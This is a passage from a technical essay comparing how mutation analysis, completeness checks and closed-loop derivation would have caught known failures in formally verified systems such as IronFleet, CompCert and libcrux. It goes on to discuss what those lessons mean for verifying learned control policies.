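*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the dispute, counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of those nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

### Which checks would have raised an alarm

In the table, we apply the three checks to each case. "Run" marks the entries where Fonseca and colleagues ran the check or a close equivalent. Every other entry is our analysis, not an experimental result.

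| Case | Kind of failure | Mutation analysis | Completeness check | Closed-loop derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, repeated requests | missing property | yes, with several changes at once (run) | yes (run) | only if executing a request twice counts as unsafe |
| CompCert, two specification gaps | missing property | possibly | probably, among many intended gaps | only if the model describes the compiled program's behaviour fully |
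| lean-zip, archive crash | missing property | yes | yes | only if the model limits memory |
| Monad, needless cancellations | missing property | yes | yes | yes, if also used to find needless restrictions |
| Chapar, photo check | vacuous property | yes | yes | yes |
| Notional, double counting | vacuous property | yes, if scored for each property | yes, among many other gaps | yes, if it calculates collateral independently |
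| libcrux, ML-KEM specification | wrong property | yes, because no proof ran | no | yes |
| Verdi and Chapar, 11 connecting-code bugs | false assumption | no | no | only if the model includes lost messages, crashes and size limits |
| Monad, test network crash | false assumption | no | no | no, since the model was already safe |
| IronFleet, build tool | tool fault | yes, because every mutant passes (run) | no | no |
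| Lean, runtime and kernel | tool fault | no | no | no |

A "yes" means the check would have reported something that pointed to the fault, but an engineer could still have overlooked that report among harmless ones. Knowing the fault also makes it much easier to say which check would have worked. For IronFleet, even people who knew what they were looking for needed thousands of attempts in one function.

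Mutation analysis does well in this table partly because several of the failures were complete. A vacuous property or a verifier that isn't running lets every mutant pass, so almost any mutant exposes the problem. A property that is only slightly too weak is much harder to notice.

None of the three checks deals well with connecting code, which contained 11 of the 16 bugs in the largest study. A derivation could cover these bugs, but only if whoever built the model thought of lost messages and interrupted disk writes, which the developers had overlooked. Ordinary testing worked better. Fonseca and colleagues wrote down what the verified program assumed about its surroundings and tested the connecting code separately against those assumptions. Together with their fuzzer, these tests detected 10 of the 11 bugs, all except one in which a function ran out of memory.

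### What carries over to learned policies

We can't use these cases to estimate how often verified systems fail, because we included most of them only because they failed. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 verified systems in use, including compilers, operating systems and aircraft software, and many of them may never have had a serious failure. Fonseca and colleagues give better evidence about where faults occur, because they searched whole systems for any kind of bug, but they studied only three prototypes.

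Missing properties probably cause a larger share of failures in learned policies than in the surveyed systems. By our count, 23 of the 32 systems in the survey have proofs of functional correctness, which show that the program computes the right result or, for compilers, that the compiled program keeps its original meaning. Networks usually have only a few properties, which cover a small part of their behaviour. So the finding that only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications doesn't imply that a network's property set is nearly complete.

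A gap in a property set is also more dangerous for a learned policy than for handwritten code. IronFleet's programmers made the server ignore repeated requests although the specification did not require it, and libcrux's programmers used the right rounding constant although the specification had the wrong one. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only if its developers make matching mistakes in the code and in its verification. In a learned policy, only training can make up for a missing property, and training protects least against rare dangers.

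A learned controller also depends on connecting code to read the sensors, scale the numbers and send commands to the motors. Suppose each position reading in the corridor arrives one step late. When the robot is at (7,2), the policy still receives p = 5, so the robot accelerates and hits the wall, even though every proof about the policy is correct. An engineer can test for such delays without analysing the network.

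Engineers can also easily test the verifier on something it should reject. Before relying on a proof that the corridor policy brakes at p = 7, they can run the same verifier on the rival policy, which holds its speed there. If the rival passes, something is wrong with the property, the verifier or the scripts around it. This test would expose a verifier that had stopped working, but probably not one that makes small rounding errors.

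Fuzzing is harder to transfer to learned policies. The 105 million fuzzing runs of lean-zip are good evidence because standard tools can detect a memory error in almost any program. No standard tool can detect that a drone has turned the wrong way, so someone has to define which states are unsafe and then use a simulator to check whether the turn leads to one of them.
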